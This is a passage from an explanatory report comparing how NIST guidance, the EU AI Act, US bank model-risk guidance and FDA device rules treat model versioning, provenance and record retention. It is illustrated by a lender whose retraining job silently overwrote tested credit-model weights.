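Under MAP 4, the lender documents the risks of each component and how it controls them. The Playbook suggests listing third-party material, including foundation models, and reviewing suppliers' release schedules and plans for changes. A bill of materials that identifies the payslip reader by its digest would be strong evidence. A spreadsheet with the entry "PaySoft payslip reader" would count as a list, but it wouldn't show which weights the lender was using in March.

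MANAGE 3 adds regular monitoring. NIST treats irregular releases, sparse documentation and poor change management as warning signs in a supplier. It also suggests including pre-trained models in the inventory and checking their performance independently. For example, the lender could run the reader on the same 500 payslips every month and save the commit hash with each result. If errors rise in the same month that the hash changes, PaySoft's update is the likely cause. Without the hash, the lender would have to ask PaySoft whether anything had changed.

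NIST notes that missing documentation makes it harder to find the root cause of a failure in a pre-trained model. But its documentation question on provenance in this subcategory is about data, such as sources, transformations and labels. It doesn't cover which parent model the supplier started from, or whether the customer has the same weights that the supplier tested.

### Logs, approvals and changes

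Under MEASURE 2.8, an organisation examines and documents risks to transparency and accountability. In the Playbook, NIST suggests keeping histories and audit logs to help find sources of error, documenting the "go" and "no/go" decisions of accountable staff, and keeping statistics on complaints and response times.

The credit officer's approval of version 7 is such a "go" decision. To be useful in September, the record needs her name, the date and the digest of the files she approved. NIST mentions the decision and the accountable person but not the files. A signed form marked "credit-risk approved" would satisfy the suggestion without identifying the version. Likewise, a prediction log that identifies the model only as "champion" would count as an audit log without showing which version made each prediction.

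The neighbouring subcategory, MEASURE 2.9, covers the model's documentation. The suggested contents include the model type, training and test data, and decision thresholds. The thresholds would include the lender's cut-off of 620, which is easy to forget.

The Playbook's best advice on versions is in MANAGE 4, which covers systems after deployment. For subcategory 4.3, on incidents and errors, NIST suggests maintaining "version history information and metadata" and a database of system changes that records the reason for each change and how staff made, tested and deployed it. For subcategory 4.2, on improvements, it encourages organisations to update systems in ways that maintain traceability for developers, users and auditors.

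A lender that followed this advice for its retraining job would have had a record for 10 March. Someone would have had to enter a reason and a test result, and might have held back the new weights because there was no test result to enter. But the stated purpose of the version history is continuous improvement, for which a note that "the March model was 1% more accurate" may be enough. An investigator needs the March and February models themselves. NIST also doesn't specify what counts as a system change, and many teams would record a new application feature but treat a scheduled retrain as routine.

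MANAGE 4.1 also suggests procedures for tracking changes to datasets, such as when someone asks a company to delete or correct their data. These procedures matter for deletion orders, and the lender could use them to link each request to the model versions that used the person's data.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST has published several companion documents to the framework, some of them more specific. One is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024, which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

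In this profile, "provenance" usually refers to the origin of what a model produces. NIST limited the profile's working group to four main topics, including content provenance, which covers ways to show where a piece of content came from, such as a watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated. These methods would help a newspaper check a photograph, but they have little to do with identifying which model scored a loan applicant.

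The profile improves on the Playbook's inventory by suggesting that entries for generative systems include the underlying foundation models and their versions, along with the source, signatures and versioning of data. If the lender did this for its payslip reader, it would at least know which release it had been using in March. But the credit model, which made the decision, isn't generative, so a lender that followed the profile literally could record only the payslip reader's version.

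### The secure development profile

NIST's SP 800-218A, also from July 2024, is the companion document that deals most directly with model files. It extends NIST's general guidance on secure software development to generative AI and to foundation models with possible military or other dangerous uses.

The general guidance already recommends that software producers archive the files and supporting data for each release, including integrity information and provenance data, and that they collect and protect provenance data for every component. For AI, the profile adds that producers should track the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives, including the libraries and pipelines used to build the model. They should also track versions of the tools that prepare the data and train the model, and provide hashes or signatures for models.

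Here, "provenance" clearly refers to the model artefact. A lender that archived every release under this guidance would still have the February weights in September, with a digest to check them against. Overwriting the only copy of version 7 would not count as archiving it.

The profile has two limits in the lender's case. Credit-risk is neither a generative model nor a foundation model, though archiving releases would still suit it. The lender also might not consider the March weights a release, since the job never registered them. A company using this guidance should define a release as any set of weights that affects a real decision. Even then, the archive would contain the right model without showing which applicants it scored, so the lender would still need the resolved version in its prediction log.

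### The draft Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, is less settled. NIST says it released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and scheduled a workshop on it for 14 January 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the draft adds priorities for AI to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and does not replace any other framework.

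The Cybersecurity Framework is useful here even without the additions. It recommends that organisations keep inventories of software and protect the integrity of stored data, and NIST's examples of such protection include digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. Model weights in a bucket are stored data, so a security team could apply the same controls to them. But security teams look mainly for unauthorised changes. The lender's retraining job had permission to write to the bucket, so a control designed only to detect intruders would not have flagged it.

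Crowell & Moring also thinks the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue companies after a security failure. If so, the contents of the final version could matter more than the profile's voluntary status suggests.

### The documentation outline

NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) also describes a proposed standard for public documentation of datasets and models. The standard leaves out whole systems, although many people had asked for them to be included, because system documentation would also have to cover design choices, interactions between models and different uses. NIST considers these topics less well studied and not yet ready for a standard.

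That is a sensible place to start, but the applicant's refusal came from a system that combined the payslip reader, the credit-risk model and the cut-off. The lender could have excellent documentation for both models and still not know which versions were running together on 3 March.

### What the three words refer to

The same words have different meanings across these documents:

| Word | Where NIST uses it | What it refers to |
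|---|---|---|
| Provenance | AI RMF 1.0, on accountability | training data |
| Provenance | Playbook, MEASURE 2.9 and MANAGE 3.2 | data |
| Provenance | Generative AI Profile | mainly generated content, sometimes data |
| Provenance | SP 800-218A | the model, its components and its derivatives |
| Traceable | AI RMF 1.0, introduction to MEASURE | the basis for managers' decisions |
| Traceability | Playbook, GOVERN 6.1 | the development process |
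| Traceability | Playbook, MANAGE 4.2 | improvements to a system |
| Version | AI RMF 1.0, update schedule | the framework document itself |
| Version | Playbook, MANAGE 4.3 | the history of a deployed system |
| Version | Generative AI Profile | data and underlying foundation models |

Guidance from NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, also emphasizes data and content. *Standardize and encourage information production* uses "provenance" for information about training data, whether AI generated a piece of content, and whether that content comes from its stated source.

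This can mislead a company that works through the documents by keyword. The lender could describe the origin of every loan record, answer each of the Playbook's questions on provenance, and honestly report that it maintains provenance, yet have no record of which model weights were trained on those loans. When a supplier promises "provenance in line with NIST guidance", the lender should ask which document the supplier means and whether the promise covers the model files.

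### The unfinished revision

NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the revision is finished. In April 2026, it also released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The revision is partly political. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a note explaining that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes needn't affect the passages on inventories, suppliers or incidents, and are more likely to affect GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and possibly MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact.

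NIST could still renumber the subcategories, so a lender's policy should cite "AI RMF 1.0, GOVERN 1.6" rather than just "GOVERN 1.6", which could later refer to a different subcategory. The lender should also save a copy of any Playbook page it relies on, since NIST can edit the page without changing its address.

NIST gives its own framework document a two-part version number. The first part changes with a major revision and the second with a minor one, and a table lists the number, date and description of every change. A lender that did the same for its credit-risk model, and kept the files, would avoid most of the trouble in September.

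Other parts of NIST may also issue relevant guidance. After its workshop on AI incidents, the agency listed future tasks that included updating its cybersecurity incident guidelines, SP 800-61, and creating resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. Advice on preserving model files would fit well there because incident teams already have to preserve evidence.

### From AI to "super intelligence"

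Anyone looking for the new documents will also need to search for "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order, Executive Order 14434, tells federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, so existing laws keep the old term.

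Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November. On 6 December, Giella (2026) wrote in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI". She added that AI companies usually use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities.

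The federal term is much broader. NIST's framework defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions. That includes a credit model with 30 weights. If "SI" simply replaces "AI", federal documents would call that model a super intelligence system. A manager who takes the phrase literally could wrongly conclude that new guidance doesn't apply to the lender.

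NIST adopted the term quickly but not everywhere. Its long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new title by 30 September, but its menu still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as SP 2400-102e2026 and used "SI" throughout. The previous edition had the same title but was numbered AI 100-2. A company whose policy cites the old number may not notice the new draft, which is open for comment until 18 December.

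### Whether the framework should be more specific

NIST deliberately left the choice of method open because it wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and to suit any technology or industry. This makes sense because a lender that uses a hosted payslip reader has no files to hash, and a hospital may use a scanner whose maker controls the model.

Tools also change quickly. When NIST released the framework in January 2023, MLflow had neither aliases nor separate records for logged models, and the OMS signature format didn't exist. If NIST had prescribed common practice at the time, it might have told companies to use stage labels such as "Production", which MLflow began to replace with aliases two months later.

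But this openness also makes it easy to claim alignment with the framework. Suppose the lender can show the following:

- an inventory that lists credit-risk, with its owner and a link to its code
- a written policy on retiring models
- the February test results and the credit officer's "go" decision
- a log of every score, with the model name "champion"
- a complaints procedure and a database of incidents

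The lender could truthfully present each of these as evidence for at least one subcategory. NIST doesn't certify organisations against the framework, so an outside check would happen only if a customer or regulator asked for one. The lender could present all this evidence with versioning turned off in its bucket, and the applicant would still be unable to find out which weights were used to score her.

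On a fair reading of the framework, this lender didn't achieve the outcomes, regardless of its documentation. MEASURE 2.5 requires an organisation to demonstrate that the system it deploys is valid and reliable, and from 11 March the scoring service ran on weights that nobody had tested. The framework therefore covers this failure, but the lender didn't know about it because the overwrite left no trace in the registry. Outcome-based guidance works only if people can tell whether an organisation has achieved the outcome, and an unversioned bucket can destroy the evidence they need.

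NIST was therefore right not to prescribe a method, but that doesn't explain why it left out the outcome. In the revision, it could ask organisations to be able to identify the exact model behind any past decision for as long as someone may dispute it, and to produce the model's files if they hold them. This wouldn't favour any product, since the lender could meet it with a separate key for each version, with S3 version IDs or with a registry that stores its own files. Storage would also cost little for models as small as the lender's.

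A customer or auditor can check a lender's claim to follow the framework without waiting for the revision. They can pick a decision from six months ago, ask for the resolved version and its digest, and watch the lender load those weights and reproduce the score.

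## What European law, bank supervisors and medical device rules require

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so nobody can fine the lender for ignoring it. The lender's legal duties depend on where it lends, whether it is a bank and which of its models is in dispute.

### Whom the EU AI Act binds, and from when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A lender that builds a credit-risk model for its own use is both. The Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so they must meet strict record-keeping rules. The Act can also cover a lender based elsewhere if someone uses the scores in the EU.

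Those rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses. The National Law Review counts credit assessment as a stand-alone use, so the applicant refused on 3 March 2026 can't rely on the rules.

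Systems already in service on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the lender is still using credit-risk in December 2027, it may argue that retraining on newer loans leaves the design unchanged. The passage explaining the exemption doesn't mention retraining, so the argument might succeed. But the lender would have to show what the design was on the starting date, which is difficult without a dated copy of the code, settings and list of features.

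### What the technical documentation must contain

Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation before a high-risk system goes into service, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which cover a good part of the four questions about a disputed decision:

| Question | What Annex IV requires | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| Which model made this decision? | the system's version and its relation to earlier versions | a digest, or the version behind each decision |
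| How was that model made? | development steps, main design choices, pre-trained systems used, and the provenance of the training data | the weights or the random seed |
| What was it tested on? | a description of the test data, with test reports that the responsible staff date and sign | a link from each report to the exact files tested |
| Who approved it? | those signed reports, and a declaration of conformity signed by a named person | the name of whoever put each later version into service |

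Annex IV also requires a description of relevant changes during the system's life. If these rules had applied on 10 March, when the job replaced the February weights, the lender would have had to consider whether its documentation was still accurate. It couldn't have done so, because nobody knew about the replacement.

Smaller companies may provide the same information on a simplified form that the European Commission must create. This could suit PaySoft, but a simplified description of a model's version may be too vague for an investigator.

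PaySoft may have duties even if its payslip reader isn't high-risk on its own. When a supplier's model becomes part of a high-risk system, the supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The lender could use that agreement to get a digest for every release and notice of every change. The duty doesn't apply to most free and open-source components, but it does apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models.

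### Ten years of documents, but not of weights

Article 18 requires providers to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* has five items:

- the technical documentation
- the documentation of the provider's quality management system
- changes approved by notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale
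- notified bodies' decisions and other documents
- the EU declaration of conformity

Model files aren't on the list. The wording of the Act suggests that the technical documentation doesn't include the weights either, although the opposite is arguable. Annex IV mostly requires descriptions and reports. Annex VII, on checks by notified bodies, separately gives those bodies access to "trained models" and their parameters if other reasonable ways of checking a system have failed. This suggests that the drafters would have mentioned weights in Annex IV if they had meant to include them.

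That access wouldn't help with a credit model. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so no notified body would normally examine the lender's weights.

A better reason to keep a digest is that the documentation has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A test report is weak evidence of that if nobody can tell which files the staff tested. A regulator could reasonably ask the lender to link the report to the files, and a digest would do that even after the lender had deleted the weights.

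The ten years start when the system goes into service, so if the lender puts a new scoring system into service in January 2028 and refuses someone in December 2037, the period ends a month after the refusal. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the technical documentation as part of the records they keep under EU financial law. Article 18 doesn't specify how the ten-year period relates to the periods in that law.

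### Logs that may expire before the complaint

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article doesn't list the model version as something to log. Its more detailed list for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, covers only the time of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

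A lender that logs only "champion" could therefore argue that it complies. The argument is weak, because a log that looks the same before and after a modification can hardly help identify it. The lender's log had this problem on 11 March, when a digest would have shown the change.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A lender that refused an applicant on 3 March and kept the log for only six months could delete it on 3 September, so the log might be gone if the applicant complained the next day.

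Six months is too short a time to keep logs of loan decisions, since applicants may take longer to discover a problem. The rule's reference to the system's purpose gives a regulator grounds to demand more than six months. Financial institutions must also keep these logs with their records under financial law, which may set a longer period.

### When retraining is a substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

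Suppose the lender's original assessment covers monthly retraining and sets limits on the error rate:

- A new model stays within the limits. The change was planned, so it isn't a substantial modification.
- The team adds the applicant's postcode as an input, and the new model treats some ethnic groups much worse. The plan didn't cover this, and the system may no longer meet the Act's requirements, so the change is probably substantial.
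- The lender starts using the same score to choose between job applicants. The weights haven't changed, but the purpose has, so this is a substantial modification.

Annex IV requires the provider to describe any planned changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The lender could therefore retrain every month without repeating the assessment, as long as it followed its plan.

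The lender also has to know what changed between versions. If it no longer has the February weights, staff can't test the February and March models side by side on new loans. They can only compare the March model's results with the old February test scores, which is fair only if they test the March model on the same loans. The lender might report in good faith that it has made no substantial modification when it has no way to tell.

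A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes the provider of the modified system. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access. Both companies need to agree on which version the original provider supplied, because either one could have caused a later fault.

### Whether the overwrite would breach the Act

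Overwriting an old model file doesn't in itself breach the Act. The lender could probably have deleted the February weights lawfully if it had documented, tested and approved their replacement. But its job put untested weights into service under version 7's name, which would very likely be a breach because the documentation would be out of date and the test reports would describe another model. Article 17 also requires procedures for managing modifications, and the job bypassed any the lender had. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

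Article 73 of the Act, on serious incidents, comes closest to protecting the weights. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in lending could count. The lender would then have to stop its retraining job from overwriting the model, but the job may have run several times before anyone reports the incident.

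White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the postponement covers only the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in another chapter, but it is unclear whether it already binds the lender, because the postponed chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system.

### US bank guidance before and after April 2026

Model risk is the harm a bank may suffer when it relies on a model's output. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on it for US banks. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance with SR 26-2. If the lender is a national bank, the guidance changed after it refused the applicant and before she complained.

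The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is much less specific about records:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | banks should keep one, and someone should be in charge of it for the whole firm | keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Models in the inventory | in use, under development or recently retired | in use or under development |
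| Contents of the inventory | purpose, inputs, component models, last update, responsible people and validation dates, among others | enough information to understand the risks |
| Variants of a model | a separate entry for each variant that needs its own validation | no specific advice |
| Documentation | detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "adequate", for example to keep operations going and manage repairs |
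| Changes to model code | only approved people can make them, and the bank logs every change | no specific advice |

SR 26-2 omits the phrase "recently retired", which is the most important loss for the applicant. Under SR 11-7, a bank that replaced version 7 in the spring should have kept it in its inventory for some time afterwards. Under SR 26-2, the inventory covers models the bank is using or developing, so a bank could remove version 7 as soon as it moved to version 8.

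Neither text requires a bank to keep the weights or a digest. The 2011 advice on code changes came closest to preventing the overwrite, because a careful examiner could have applied the same standard to weights. A scheduled job that replaced a model without leaving a record would not have met that standard.

SR 26-2 still gives grounds for criticising the use of the untested March weights. It says that validation generally happens before a model is first used, and that a bank that urgently needs to use an unvalidated model should pay closer attention to the model's limitations. The lender did neither, because its staff didn't know it had a new model.

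### Who falls outside SR 26-2

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or activities outside traditional community banking. It may not cover lenders that aren't banks.

SR 26-2 also covers only part of the decision about the applicant. It applies to credit-risk, which is a statistical model. The payslip reader is a language model, and SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, as well as agentic AI, which acts with some independence. The definition of a model also seems to exclude the cut-off of 620, which is a simple fixed rule. A bank could therefore follow the guidance for credit-risk and still have no record of which payslip reader supplied the income figure. SR 26-2 leaves controls for the tools it excludes to the bank's risk management.

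The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, which accompanied the change, rescinded several other documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, the kind of model used to refuse the applicant. The OCC also announced in the bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Scoring thousands of people with an untested model might meet that threshold, though overwriting one file probably would not.

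US lenders do have binding record-keeping duties under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and covers banks and other lenders. For 25 months after notifying a consumer loan applicant of a decision, they must generally keep the application, other recorded information used to evaluate the applicant and the reasons for any refusal. For a refusal on 3 March 2026, that means until April 2028, well after the September complaint. The rule's official commentary on computerised decisions concerns the data a lender enters into its system, so the rule probably doesn't cover the model's weights. If so, the lender would have to keep the income figure it used but not the model that turned it into a score.

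### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence". The framework has 16 components in six groups. It covers credit decisions, but the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, so it would suit the payslip reader better than credit-risk.

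The framework deals with records in several places, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary:

- **Inventory:** A bank's inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, provenance, degree of autonomy, monitoring and back-up arrangements. A complete inventory may also support approval at important stages of a system's life.
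- **Provenance:** A bank may consider provenance when it decides how risky a use is, along with factors such as the effect on customers and whether anyone can reverse a decision.
- **Lineage:** Data governance may cover the lineage and retention of data, including new data such as prompts, outputs and logs.
- **Changes:** A bank may document a system's purpose and limits before deployment and again after a material change.

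The OCC places auditability in the documentation component of the "Assurance" group, which concerns evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. For the lender, useful evidence would be a prediction log that an examiner could match to an archived model.

The OCC also advises examiners that a bank may classify risk by a system's consequences instead of its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By that reasoning, a credit model with 30 weights may need better records than a chatbot with billions of weights.

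But almost everything in the summary is something a bank "may" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank with no record of its payslip reader's provenance wouldn't breach it. The framework is useful to banks because it shows what an examiner might ask.

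State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

### Arguments for and against lighter rules

According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people considered the 2011 text overly prescriptive yet unclear in important places, and examiners had long treated it as if it were law. A small bank could spend a lot of time on paperwork for a model that hardly affected anyone. The OCC (2026) presented the agencies' move away from that text as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on the greatest risks.

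The old guidance also suited language models poorly, especially hosted ones, which a bank can't inspect. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying the 2011 text rigidly to such models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new text because it left room for responsible innovation. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

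The *American Banker* article objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and someone responsible for monitoring it. The new text recommends clear responsibilities but leaves the bank to define them, and it offers no specific advice for generative models. The article warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. A bank that kept no records because of the exclusion would have nothing to show them.

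Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also criticised the November framework. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complains that the framework ignores the risk of a model refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, both of which would depend on version records.

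Better Markets also objects that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. This is only partly fair. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, they do have a role, which includes naming accountable executives, but this too is something they "may" do. Better Markets also calls the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and it has a point. Under the framework, examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category and banks don't have to set a separate limit on AI risk, yet it suggests that boards may set one.

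The case for flexibility is strongest where methods differ, such as how often to validate a model or how to test one from a supplier. It is much weaker for records of retired models, which are inexpensive to keep and hard to reconstruct later. The agencies could have shortened the old guidance without dropping the part about those records.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is stricter about models that change. Software that diagnoses disease often counts as a medical device, which the manufacturer usually can't sell until the FDA has authorised it. A significant change normally needs a new submission, which would be slow for a manufacturer that wants to retrain its model every few months.

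In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance recommends three parts:

1. **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
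2. **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with the scores that each new version has to reach.
3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided each new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms.

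1. The FDA authorises version 1.0, which finds 90% of the strokes, together with the plan.
2. The company retrains the model. Version 1.1 finds 92% and raises no more false alarms, so the company releases it, records the results and tells users what has changed.
3. The next candidate finds 88%. The company records the failure and doesn't release it.
4. The company wants the program to read children's scans. The plan doesn't cover this, so it needs a new submission.

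The guidance recommends that the impact assessment compare the device with each change made against the unchanged device, which here is version 1.0. This prevents a gradual decline in performance. If the company compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could reduce the detection rate from 90% to 80%.

Version 1.0 remains important after every hospital has replaced it. Many manufacturers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the existing device has been changed under a plan, they can legally use only the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. If the company had overwritten version 1.0's weights, it would still have the old test results but couldn't run that version on newer scans.

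### Records of each device version

Unlike the guidance on these plans, the FDA's quality rules are binding, and since February 2026 they have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must control and document design changes. They must also keep records for at least the device's lifetime, as they define it, or two years after release, whichever is longer. Stand-alone software must include its version number in the identifier that users can see.

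Another standard, IEC 62304, comes closer to requiring manufacturers to keep the weights. Manufacturers who follow it must archive each released version of their software, along with its documentation and a record of how they built it. The weights are part of the software a hospital runs, so an archive without them would be incomplete. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it and many manufacturers use it.

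If the stroke program's manufacturer ran a job like the lender's, which replaced the weights of a released version without a test or a new version number, it would depart from the authorised plan and almost certainly breach the quality rules. The FDA can treat a device changed this way as adulterated or misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

These duties fall on the manufacturer, so a hospital investigating a missed stroke still needs its own record of which model version analyzed the scan.

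European medical device law generally requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years after they sell the last device of a type, or 15 years for implants. This retention period is more useful than the AI Act's, which starts with the first sale. From August 2028, AI in many medical devices will come under both laws. EU amendments allow the Commission to limit some AI Act duties where product law already provides equal protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify those duties.

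### The three regimes compared

The table assumes that a scheduled job overwrites the only copy of a model file while the model is in use.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | US bank guidance | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | providers, and deployers for some duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 | nobody; SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks above $30 billion, and the OCC framework at examiners | manufacturers |
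| Records | technical documentation and automatic logs | none required; an inventory is "common industry practice" | design changes, test results and other quality records |
| How long | ten years for documents, at least six months for logs | no set period | the device's lifetime, and at least two years after release |
| Is losing the old file a breach? | probably not, if the provider has documented the old and new models | no | not explicitly, but it would conflict with IEC 62304 |
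| Is running the untested replacement a breach? | very likely | not of the guidance, but supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of law | almost certainly |
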